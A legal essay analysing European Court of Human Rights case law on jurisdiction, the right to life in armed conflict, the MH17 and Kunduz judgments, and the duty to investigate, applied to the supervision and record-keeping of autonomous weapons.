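*Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died in Basra in 2003, when the United Kingdom was an occupying power. The European Court of Human Rights held that all six were within British jurisdiction, because the United Kingdom had taken responsibility for security in south-east Iraq and they died during or in connection with its security operations. One was a woman killed when a British patrol exchanged fire with unidentified gunmen. Nobody knew which side had fired the bullet, but the Court found jurisdiction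 over her too, because the patrol had joined the fight. An occupying state would therefore be unlikely to avoid jurisdiction by arguing that none of its soldiers had selected a particular victim.

In *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001), the Court refused to examine a NATO air strike on a television building in Belgrade. It later explained that Article 1 did not cover "an instantaneous extraterritorial act". Under that approach, dropping a bomb on people does not by itself bring them within a State's jurisdiction.

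### Georgia v. Russia (II)

The Court applied similar reasoning to a whole war in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*. Russia and Georgia had fought for five days in August 2008, and the Grand Chamber held by eleven votes to six that Russia did not have jurisdiction over events in the active phase of the fighting (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict*, 2021). The majority thought that neither side controlled territory while both were fighting for it "in a context of chaos", and that this also ruled out control over individuals.

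The judges had to distinguish earlier cases about shootings. In one, forces in northern Cyprus fired at a crowd from close range and wounded a woman standing in territory that Turkey did not control, and the Court accepted that she was within Turkish jurisdiction. The majority said such cases concerned isolated and specific acts "involving an element of proximity", unlike bombing and shelling by an army. They also gave practical reasons for not judging active fighting, including the large number of victims and the difficulty of establishing what had happened. If States wanted the Court to judge such fighting, they would have to provide the legal basis, but humanitarian law still bound the armies in the meantime.

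*Georgia v Russia*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, criticises this approach as restrictive and cites a judge who called the separation of active hostilities from other events a "fallacy of methodology". The result is uncomfortable because a State may have to answer in Strasbourg for shooting one person across a fence but not for shelling a town, which endangers far more people.

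### The departure in 2025

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than a month after the Court had held a hearing on earlier complaints about the conflict. The Grand Chamber then reconsidered the question of jurisdiction in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It held that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its military attacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. The unanimous decision covered victims in areas that Ukraine still controlled (European Court of Human Rights' *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025)).

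The judges relied on the planning behind the attacks, which Russia had carried out over several years to take control of Ukrainian territory and its people. They said this was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos" and that, by planning and executing the attacks, Russia had "assumed a degree of responsibility" over the individuals affected.

This reverses the practical result of the Georgian case for a war of conquest, but the Court did not overrule that case. It said it had to "reflect anew" because the invasion was an unprecedented attack on the values of the Council of Europe. It also restated *Banković* without criticising it. The distinction between planning and chaos is weak, however. According to a passage quoted in the 2021 judgment, most analysts thought Russia's operations in Georgia were well planned, and the majority in that case accepted that Russian forces had been trying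 to establish control over parts of the country. A later Court could treat the idea of chaos as abandoned or confine the 2025 ruling to invasions on a similar scale. A planned campaign to take territory probably creates jurisdiction, but it remains uncertain whether a single strike does.

### A munition that crosses a border

Suppose an operator in one European State launches a munition that flies 20 kilometres into a neighbouring State, searches a valley for armed men and kills a farmer. If the first State's army already occupied the valley, the farmer was within that State's jurisdiction. The same is probably true after 2025 if the launch was part of a planned campaign to seize the valley.

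A one-off strike on an armed group, with no territorial aim, is much harder to classify. The operator's presence in the attacking state does not help the farmer's family, because in *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), a case about visas, the Court held that a decision taken at home does not create jurisdiction merely because it affects people abroad. The family's best precedent may be *Carter v. Russia* (2021), about the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London. There the Court found jurisdiction because Russia's agents had exercised physical power over his life in a situation of "proximate targeting".

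The operator of the munition was not near the farmer and did not choose him. If the Court required both proximity and choice of victim, a State would owe its victims less the less it knew about whom its weapon would kill, which would perversely reward States for using autonomous weapons. The family could reply that the munition itself was near the farmer. It may have circled above him for several minutes, which gave the State more power over his life than a passing bomber has. In *Carter*, however, two men took the poison to their victim, and the Court has never treated a machine's presence as equivalent to that of a State's agents. Doing so would be a new step but not a large one, since the operator uses the munition to reach someone whom an agent would otherwise have had to approach.

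Without jurisdiction, the family cannot win under the Convention, however badly the operator supervised the munition. Humanitarian law would still apply if the strike was part of an armed conflict. Because Russia has left the Convention system, the Court cannot judge an attack that Russian forces carry out with an autonomous weapon today, but it can still judge the conduct of Ukraine and the other member States.

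### Deaths that humanitarian law permits

Where the Convention does apply, Article 2 is poorly suited to armed conflict. Humanitarian law generally allows killing enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, but Article 2's list of permitted aims does not include this. Proportionality also has a different meaning in war, as explained earlier.

The drafters dealt with this problem in Article 15, which lets a State derogate from, or formally suspend, some of its obligations in a war or other public emergency. A State may not derogate from the right to life "except in respect of deaths resulting from lawful acts of war", and it must inform the Secretary General of the Council of Europe of any derogation. The Human Rights Law Centre at the University of Nottingham told the Court in the Ukrainian case that no State had ever used the exception for lawful acts of war.

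States have preferred to argue that they do not need to derogate from the Convention, and their main authority is *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014). British soldiers in Iraq captured Tarek Hassan in 2003 while looking for his brother and held him in a military camp. Article 5 of the Convention lists the permitted grounds for detention but does not mention prisoners of war or civilians interned for security reasons, and the United Kingdom had not derogated. The Grand Chamber nevertheless interpreted Article 5 to allow these kinds of detention under the Geneva Conventions. It limited this interpretation to international armed conflicts and said it would apply humanitarian law in this way only if the State specifically asked it to.

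France and other governments want the Court to do the same with Article 2, so that a death from a lawful act of war would not breach the right to life even without a derogation. The Nottingham centre thought this was arguable but acknowledged that it would require "a significant departure" from the text. This textual objection is stronger than it was for detention, because Article 15 specifically lets States derogate for deaths from lawful acts of war. But a strict reading would make almost every enemy soldier's death a violation, including those a defending army caused in lawful combat. The Court seems very unlikely to accept this.

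In 2025, the European Court of Human Rights examined only attacks that broke humanitarian law, and expressly left open how it would treat killings that complied with that law. It said that humanitarian law never applies "to the complete exclusion" of the Convention. Humanitarian law is a tool for interpreting what Convention rights mean in war.

The British government had asked for a narrower approach, arguing that humanitarian law takes priority in an international conflict and warning the judges against adding duties they had developed for peacetime. If the government is right, any requirement to supervise a weapon in battle or be able to stop it comes almost entirely from humanitarian law, and judgments such as *McCann* add little. The Geneva Academy, which also intervened, pointed out that the duty to take precautions in attack already resembles the Court's rules on planning and control.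 The disagreement therefore matters less for planning than for the decision to kill, where the two bodies of law differ most.

### Bombs on Katyr-Yurt

In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the Court judged heavy bombing by ordinary Article 2 standards. In February 2000 a large group of Chechen fighters entered the village of Katyr-Yurt, and Russian aircraft dropped bombs with a damage radius of more than a kilometre. Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces died as the family tried to leave. The case about the refugee convoy is separate, although the Court decided both on the same day.

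The Court accepted that the fighters' presence might justify lethal force and that Russia might need military aircraft and artillery. But Russia had not declared martial law or a state of emergency, and it had not derogated under Article 15, so the Court assessed the operation against "a normal legal background". It held that dropping such bombs on a populated area without first evacuating the civilians was incompatible with the caution expected of a law-enforcement body in a democratic society.

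*Isayeva* remains important because *Hassan* concerned only international conflicts. A European government fighting rebels on its own territory, without a derogation, could not assume that humanitarian law would relax Article 2. If its army sent a munition to search a village for people with rifles, the Court could apply much the same test as it applies to the police. The army might then have less freedom to use the munition against rebels than against an invader, which some military lawyers would find strange. A government that wants the wartime rules can try to derogate and explain why it needs them.

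### The missile that hit flight MH17

The 2025 judgment's section on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 comes closest to a ruling on a weapon that cannot recognise civilians. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Russia had supplied the missile and its launcher, and the missile was fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired it, because Russia was responsible for both.

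A complete Buk system has eleven vehicles, including a command post and a separate radar for finding targets. This launcher, a Buk-TELAR, was operating alone. It had its own radar but, according to the Dutch government, could positively identify only its own side's military aircraft and marked every other aircraft as a "foe". Russia did not contest this evidence, and the Court accepted it. Ukraine had closed the airspace up to about ten kilometres because of weapons with a shorter range than the Buk's. Airliners were still flying above that height, and a Buk can reach targets at 24 kilometres.

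The Court adopted a Dutch criminal court's findings on what the crew intended. Firing a Buk takes training and a set procedure, so the crew had not launched the missile by accident. They had meant to destroy the aircraft and knew everyone aboard would die, but had most likely mistaken it for a military plane.

#### How the judges treated the mistake

The judges first asked whether the attack complied with humanitarian law, because only if it did could that law conflict with Article 2. The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake breaches this principle. The Court did not settle the question, saying it would have to do so only if someone showed that such a mistake had occurred. It added that an important consideration was whether those in charge had done "everything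 feasible to verify" the target.

Russia had given no information about any checks. It had also refused requests from investigators and a Dutch magistrate to identify the crew and interview the commander of a missile brigade. The Court inferred that nobody had taken other measures to verify the target. It held that using the launcher alone, without another way to identify military targets accurately, breached the principle of distinction, and that the failure to take further measures also breached the duty to take precautions. The attack was therefore indiscriminate and could not be a lawful act of war. Since it also served none of the aims listed in Article 2, it violated the right to life.

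The Court found a separate breach of the duty to protect life. The Dutch government had listed several things that Russia could have done:

- close Russian airspace near the border, which would have kept airliners bound for Russia out of the area;
- have air traffic controllers tell the crew whether civilian aircraft were nearby;
- inform Ukraine that the launcher was there;
- issue a warning to airlines.

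The judges called these "the very minimum steps" for a State deploying such a destructive weapon in those circumstances.

#### What follows for a machine's mistake

An autonomous weapon could have the same defect as the launcher's radar, which had no category for civilian aircraft. Suppose an army gives its own soldiers a radio tag and programs a munition to attack any armed person without one. Even if its sensors work perfectly, the munition will attack an allied soldier, a police officer or a farmer with a shotgun as an enemy. After MH17, an army that used this munition by itself among civilians would find it very hard to show that it had respected the principle of distinction.

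The judgment also suggests that the State could compensate for a weapon's poor ability to identify targets. It could close the airspace, which is a form of context control, or give the crew reports from air traffic control on what was happening at that moment. The Court's approval of such reports is probably the closest it has come to expecting live information during an attack in war. But air traffic controllers already knew where the airliners were, and no equivalent service tracks villagers on foot, so the Court might not expect as much of an army fighting in a village.

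The passage on verification in the MH17 judgment is the most useful one for a State whose software has made a mistake. The judges looked at what the people in charge had done to check the target. A State could show such checks without identifying anyone who had formed a belief about the victim. It could point to trials, a narrow target profile, a recent reconnaissance flight and an operator who was watching. The honest belief rule would be little help to that State, because it concerns what a person thought. In this respect, a machine's mistake may be easier to defend in war than in policing.

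But the standard would be more demanding in another way, because a sincere belief is not enough if the army could feasibly have done more to verify the target. If a commander knew that the software confused shovels with rifles, and an operator could have checked each picture in five seconds, launching the munition without that check would be hard to defend. If a check would have taken ten minutes while the unit was under fire, the State would have a much better argument for launching without one.

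The Court did not decide whether a person must verify the target or whether good software could do so. It also did not decide whether a check before launch is enough for a weapon that then spends half an hour searching for a target. A crew decided to fire at the aircraft, so the Buk was not an autonomous weapon in this attack. The crew's presence did not prevent the deaths, since they apparently had no way to tell an airliner from a military plane. The MH17 judgment is therefore better authority for requiring that people have adequate information than for requiring only that they be present.

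### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Humanitarian law has a rule that closely resembles a duty to intervene. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Protocol covers international conflicts, and some States, including Türkiye, have not joined it. The ICRC's study of customary law concluded that a similar duty binds every party to any armed conflict, but phrased it as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

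The European Court of Human Rights' 2025 judgment does not settle what this duty means for autonomous weapons. In the MH17 case, the Court relied on other parts of Article 57, especially the duty to verify targets.

#### Whether an army must be able to notice and abort

On a narrow reading, the duty binds only people who discover a problem and can act on it. The United Kingdom took this position when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, stating that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The words "becomes apparent" support this reading, because something must be apparent to somebody. Long-standing practice also supports it, since governments do not regard it as a breach when a gunner fires an ordinary shell, then sees a bus drive towards the target and cannot stop the shell.

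The narrow reading seems to reward an army for buying weapons that its operators cannot monitor or stop. If one brigade buys munitions with cameras and abort commands, its operators have to stop a strike when they see children. Another brigade could save money by buying munitions without these features, and its operators would never have that duty. A rule meant to spare civilians should not reduce an army's legal risk for choosing the cheaper munition.

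Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If a brigade has munitions with and without an abort command, and the one with the command would do the job as well, this duty favours that one. The duty to cancel would then apply during the flight. An army can therefore breach Article 57 by choosing a munition that nobody can stop, even if the duty to cancel does not by itself require an abort command on every weapon.

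A commander can have good reasons to choose a munition without a radio link. The link may reveal the operator's position, or the enemy may be jamming every frequency. The munition with a link may also carry a larger warhead and so endanger more people nearby. The term "feasible" allows for such reasons. But a ministry would find it harder to rely on the lack of an alternative if it had decided years earlier not to buy one. Humanitarian law is unclear on how far feasibility depends on earlier procurement decisions. The Court's approach to planning gives it a reason to examine those decisions, although the British government would object that this adds a peacetime duty to the law of war.

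#### Which attack the operator must stop

It is also unclear when the attack begins if a munition searches for a long time. If it begins at launch, the duty to cancel applies throughout the search. An operator who learns after ten minutes that refugees have entered the area must then cancel the attack if possible, even though the munition has not yet found a target. If each strike is a separate attack, the duty might begin only when the munition selects somebody, perhaps a few seconds before impact. Nobody would then have decided on that particular attack in the usual sense, so it would be harder to say who had to verify the target beforehand.

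The view that the attack begins at launch fits the purpose of the rule better. It is also fairer to the operator, who would have time to respond. But it implies that a single attack may last half an hour and include several strikes, and that information about one target may not be a reason to call off the rest.

Article 57 does not specify that a person must detect the grounds for suspending an attack. Software could suspend an attack when a munition's camera detects a red cross or a crowd, and doing this reliably would help the army comply. Deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive is more difficult because it depends on the target's importance, which may change during the flight. For example, a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross becomes a less important target if the column turns back, but the munition cannot account for this unless somebody updates it.

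### The same munition in three settings

Suppose a State has a munition that searches an area for up to 30 minutes and attacks people carrying rifles. The munition has a camera, a data link and an abort command. The table shows how the law would probably treat it in a police operation at home, in an occupied town abroad, and in a battle between two armies.

| | Policing | Occupation | Open battle |
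|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Convention apply? | Yes | Yes, if the State controls the town | Probably in a planned campaign to take territory; otherwise uncertain |
| Is carrying a rifle enough to justify an attack? | No | Usually not | Often, if it shows that the person is an enemy fighter |
| What must a supervisor look for? | The threat, alternatives to killing, surrender | Those things, and whether the person is taking part in hostilities | Civilians, wounded or surrendering soldiers, excessive harm |
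| Could the State use it without a data link? | Almost never | Rarely | Sometimes, for a short search where civilians are absent |

Occupation is the most difficult setting for a target profile because two sets of rules can apply on the same street. The occupying army may be fighting an organised enemy unit at one end and policing the residents at the other. The Geneva Academy argued in the Ukrainian case that the stricter rules of law enforcement should govern when there is doubt about a person's status, function or conduct. A rifle does not remove that doubt, because the man carrying it might be a fighter, a local police officer or a shopkeeper afraid of looters. If the Court accepted the Academy's argument, someone would have to resolve the doubt before the munition struck and consider whether a patrol could arrest the man instead.

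These rules might bind a State even if it is not formally an occupying power. In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), Dutch-led personnel ran a checkpoint in Iraq, and a passenger died when someone fired at his car. The Netherlands was not an occupying power, but the Court found that the Netherlands had jurisdiction because it was asserting authority over people who passed through the checkpoint. It would probably also have had jurisdiction over drivers if the checkpoint had used an automatic gun.

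The munition is easiest to justify in open battle. If only enemy soldiers remain in the trench line it searches, a uniform and a rifle may be enough to identify a lawful target. But humanitarian law still protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight because of surrender, capture or wounds. Using a munition without a link to an operator could therefore become unlawful against one soldier within seconds while remaining lawful against most of the others. The army would have to keep the search short or give the software a reliable way to recognise surrender, which is harder than recognising a rifle.

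Some lawyers argue that an aggressor's killings can never be "lawful acts of war". If they are right, even careful human supervision would not make those killings lawful under Article 2. The Court left the question unresolved in 2025 because neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands had asked it to consider it. The Nottingham centre advised against the argument because it feared that judges would have to rule on which side started each war.

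The setting can also change while the munition is in the air. An army may capture a town at noon, and by the afternoon it may be guarding or policing the people it fought that morning. A target profile written for the battle would then be dangerous. A timer might be enough to prevent a late strike if the commander knew when the fighting would end, but somebody would need to call the munition back if the enemy surrendered unexpectedly ten minutes into a half-hour search.

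## What a State must be able to show after a death

If nobody calls the munition back and it kills a soldier who has surrendered, the State has to investigate how that happened. The Court introduced this duty in *McCann*, reasoning that a ban on arbitrary killing would be ineffective in practice without a procedure for reviewing whether lethal force was lawful. The duty matters for the design of autonomous weapons because investigators can examine only the evidence that was kept.

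### What an investigation must be able to do

An investigation must be capable of establishing the facts, determining whether the force was justified, identifying those responsible and, where appropriate, leading to their punishment. The European Court of Human Rights calls this a duty of means, not of result. The authorities do not breach it just because their inquiry ends without an answer, and the family has no right to a prosecution or conviction. But the authorities must take whatever reasonable steps they can to secure the evidence, and they must act without waiting for the family to complain. The investigators should be independent of the people involved.

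In *Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands* (2007), the Court found the investigation of a fatal police shooting inadequate, partly because the authorities had not examined the officers' weapons or ammunition and had not kept the officers apart before questioning them. A similar failing with an autonomous weapon might be installing a software update before copying the version that ran during the attack.

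The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Benzer and Others v. Turkey* (2013) concerns records closer to those of a munition. On 26 March 1994 military aircraft bombed two Kurdish villages, killing 38 villagers, according to Sinclair Webb's *ECHR Ruling on Kuşkonar is A Landmark Decision*. The Court criticised the authorities for not investigating the flight log, which might have helped to identify those responsible. This supports a duty to examine existing records, but not necessarily a duty to create them.

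When someone dies through negligence, a civil claim for compensation is often a sufficient remedy. But if it is unclear at first whether the death was an accident, the European Court of Human Rights requires an effective investigation. It has also required criminal investigations into some negligent deaths, including in military activities, where the fault went beyond carelessness or an error of judgement. A commander who launched a munition despite a known software defect might well be at fault in this way.

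### The air strike near Kunduz

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) shows in detail how investigators can reconstruct a commander's decision. On 3 September 2009 insurgents in Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents enlisted nearby villagers to siphon off fuel. A German officer, Colonel K., ordered an airstrike, and at 1.49 the next morning American F-15 aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs on the tankers. The explosions killed Abdul Hanan's sons, Abdul Bayan, 12, and Nesarullah, eight. Nobody has established the total number of deaths, and reports range from 14 to 142.

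The colonel's command centre had received video of the scene, and an informant had said there were no civilians on the sandbank. The colonel had the informant called at least seven times to check this. To get the F-15s, he declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although they were not. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but he refused. He also chose smaller bombs than the pilots had recommended.

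Germany's Federal Prosecutor General questioned the colonel, a sergeant who had assisted him, and two other soldiers from the command centre. The main issue was what the colonel had believed, and the prosecutor accepted that he had expected to hit only insurgents. It was the middle of the night, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and his description matched the video. Nothing in the radio traffic suggested that the colonel expected civilian deaths. The prosecutor closed the case in April 2010.

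### Why the Court accepted the investigation

Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights only about the investigation, so the judges did not decide whether the strike was lawful. A majority of the Grand Chamber found that Germany had jurisdiction for the purposes of this complaint, and the Grand Chamber then held unanimously that the investigation had not breached Article 2.

The European Court of Human Rights did find faults in the investigation. It said the colonel should not have taken part in some of the early interviews and visits. The first team to reach the sandbank consisted of soldiers under his command, and the prosecutor closed the case four days after Hanan filed a criminal complaint, without hearing him. But the Court thought none of this had undermined the result, because radio recordings and thermal images supported the colonel's account. Investigators had secured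 this evidence immediately, and it "could not be tampered with". The Court concluded that they had reliably established the facts, including how the colonel had verified the target.

Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, found this conclusion unconvincing. Hanan had argued that the prosecutor should have investigated further whether the colonel was negligent in assuming that no civilians were there. A German parliamentary inquiry found that he had broken some rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, though it called his decision understandable. People can therefore still disagree about whether the force was justified after an adequate investigation.

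In this case, machine records helped because there was a human account to compare them with. The German government said that people near the tankers appeared on the thermal images as dots of heat. The images could not show whether a dot was a fighter or an eight-year-old boy, or how the colonel interpreted it. If a munition had searched the river by itself and classified the dots as fighters, the images might have been just as good, but no person would have assessed those dots before the strike. The prosecutor could only have asked the operator what they had expected the munition to find.

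That operator might escape prosecution as easily as the colonel did. But an inquiry under Article 2 must be able to decide whether the force was justified, and where necessary it must examine the planning. In the Kunduz case, the colonel's belief was central both to his criminal liability and to whether the strike was lawful. With an autonomous weapon, establishing the operator's innocence may not settle whether the strike was lawful.

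### When the State has to provide the explanation

Families who sue a State usually have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, which is very difficult if the State holds the evidence. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights explained when this burden shifts. Agit Salman, a 45-year-old taxi driver with no history of heart problems, was in good health when police in Adana arrested him early on 28 April 1992. About a day later, officers took him to hospital, where a doctor pronounced him dead. He had a broken breastbone, and his left foot was bruised and swollen.

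The government said he had died of a heart attack and that an officer had broken the bone while giving cardiac massage. The officers first mentioned a massage four years after the death. They also denied interrogating him, and there were no records of when detainees left their cells.

The Grand Chamber held that strong presumptions arise when events lie "wholly, or in large part, within the exclusive knowledge of the authorities". The State may then have to give "a satisfactory and convincing explanation". Turkey gave no such explanation, so the Court held it responsible for Salman's death. The Court found a separate violation in the investigation, because the post-mortem was too poor to establish how and when he was injured, and prosecutors had charged ten officers without evidence of which of them had hurt him.

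The European Court of Human Rights has since extended the principle beyond police custody. In armed conflicts, it can apply to people found dead in an area under the authorities' exclusive control if there is initial evidence that State agents were involved. More generally, the Court expects the State to explain what happened when the Court cannot establish the facts for reasons "objectively attributable" to the authorities. If a government withholds crucial documents, the Court may draw strong inferences against it.

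### When the explanation lies in the software

A strike in an open valley is less hidden than a death in a police cell, and witnesses may be able to say that a shepherd was leaning on a stick. But only the State or its supplier can find out what the munition detected and why it attacked him. The Court could reasonably treat those facts as largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge. The family would probably still need some initial evidence of whose munition it was, such as a serial number on a fragment. Even that might not be enough if both sides used the same model.

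Musco Eklund expects such cases to be particularly difficult for States that use machine learning, because nobody may be able to explain what the software did. She concludes that the duty to investigate requires autonomous weapons to be explainable, predictable and reliable. She reasons partly that a duty of means requires a State to have "the means necessary" for an investigation. But in law a "duty of means" is a duty to make a proper effort, so it does not by itself require a particular kind of technology. Her conclusion has a better basis in the rule that an investigation must be *capable* of determining whether force was justified. A State that buys a weapon whose decisions nobody can reconstruct has itself created the obstacle to such an investigation.

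The duty to investigate and the burden of explanation could lead to different results. Suppose independent experts spend a year examining the software and still cannot say why it selected the shepherd as a target. The State may have met its duty to investigate, because it made every reasonable effort. But it has no convincing explanation for the death, so under *Salman* the Court might still hold it responsible for an unjustified killing.

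Keeping parts of an investigation file secret would not necessarily breach the right to life. In the Kunduz case, Hanan's lawyer saw only the unclassified parts of the file, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the file contained sensitive military information. But the prosecutor had seen the classified material. If a manufacturer refused to show investigators its software, the State could hardly justify the refusal by citing a contract it had itself signed.

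The investigators would also need experts who had not helped to build or approve the weapon. In Salman's case, the government relied on a doctor who had signed the disputed forensic report, and the European Court of Human Rights said she could not claim to be objective. An engineer who had certified the target profile would be in a similar position. Armies that leave all technical knowledge to the manufacturer may have no other experts to consult.

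### What supervision should leave behind

These judgments suggest what records a State should keep when someone supervises an autonomous weapon. The Court has never said what such a weapon must record, so the list below is an inference from what investigators would need in order to establish the facts, assess the use of force and identify those responsible.

| Record | What it could help to establish | Closest equivalent in the Kunduz inquiry |
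|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the victim and people nearby were doing | Thermal images from the F-15s |
| The weapon's classifications, and the software version | What the weapon identified the victim as | The informant's reports that only insurgents were there |
| What appeared on the operator's screen | Whether the operator could have noticed a mistake | Video in the command centre |
| The time available to the operator | Whether there was a real chance to intervene | About 40 minutes between the F-15s' arrival and the bombing |
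| Each command given or withheld | Who decided what, and when | The order to bomb and the refusal of a low pass |

Decisions not to give a command are the hardest to record. The pilots had suggested a low pass, so investigators knew that the colonel had rejected one. If an operator watches a munition and decides not to press the abort button, the log may be blank. Designers could have the system prompt the operator to confirm seeing the target, or the operator could say aloud what they see. Both take time, but they would give investigators something to examine.

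A munition with a warhead will probably destroy its memory when it hits the target, so it has to transmit its records before impact. If jamming cuts the link, the record ends at the same moment as human supervision, and investigators will know least about the strikes that nobody supervised. A recorder built to survive the explosion might help, if someone could recover it.

Fighting can excuse gaps in the physical evidence. The German team that went to the sandbank came under fire, and local people had already removed the bodies. The Court says States must apply the duty to investigate realistically in such conditions. But an army can read data on its own servers without sending anyone into a combat zone, so it would have less excuse for losing that data.

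Some of the evidence would date from long before the strike, such as test results and the names of those who approved the target profile. Musco Eklund points out that the Court also requires investigators to take all reasonable steps to uncover any racist motive. Software has no motives, but biased training data could make it mistake members of one ethnic group for fighters more often than members of other groups. A log of a single strike would not show this, so investigators would need error rates for different groups, which the State can provide only if someone has measured them.

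### Whether a log is better than a soldier's memory

A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that they make investigations easier. Soldiers forget, and some lie to protect each other. The officers in Adana gave a new explanation after four years, and in the Kunduz case the judges tolerated the colonel's involvement in the inquiry largely because there were recordings. If an autonomous weapon stores every image and classification with the exact time, investigators may learn more about its attack from those records than from any witness.

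This objection is strong on the facts. The software may also allow a test that nobody could carry out on a soldier. If the State has kept the sensor data and the version of the software that was used, engineers can remove a fishing rod from the picture, run the classification again and see whether the score falls. A soldier's account of why he fired may be only a sincere guess, so it would be unfair to demand a complete explanation of the machine's classification.

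A record of a weapon's outputs may not show why it selected a target. If the weapon mistook a fishing rod for a rifle, the log entry might give only "armed person, 96 per cent" and the time of the attack. A new test might show that the rod caused the mistake, but investigators would still need documents and witnesses to find out why the designers treated carrying a rifle as a sufficient reason to attack, and whether anybody considered an arrest.

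The log may also contain no record of anyone judging the force necessary. Brehm, whom Musco Eklund cites, argues that people must be involved in algorithmic targeting in a way that lets them explain the reasoning behind a decision in the concrete circumstances. Investigators could then question someone about the particular strike. Whether Article 2 requires such a person is the same unsettled question as whether a human must assess each use of force, and the duty to investigate does not settle it. A State could argue that the people responsible are those who approved the profile and launched the weapon, and that its records identify them.

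The duty to investigate therefore supports keeping records more strongly than it supports supervising the weapon live. An unsupervised munition with an excellent recorder might leave better evidence than a supervised one with no recording of the operator's screen. However, the recording would not make the strike lawful, and it might prove that the victim had threatened nobody.
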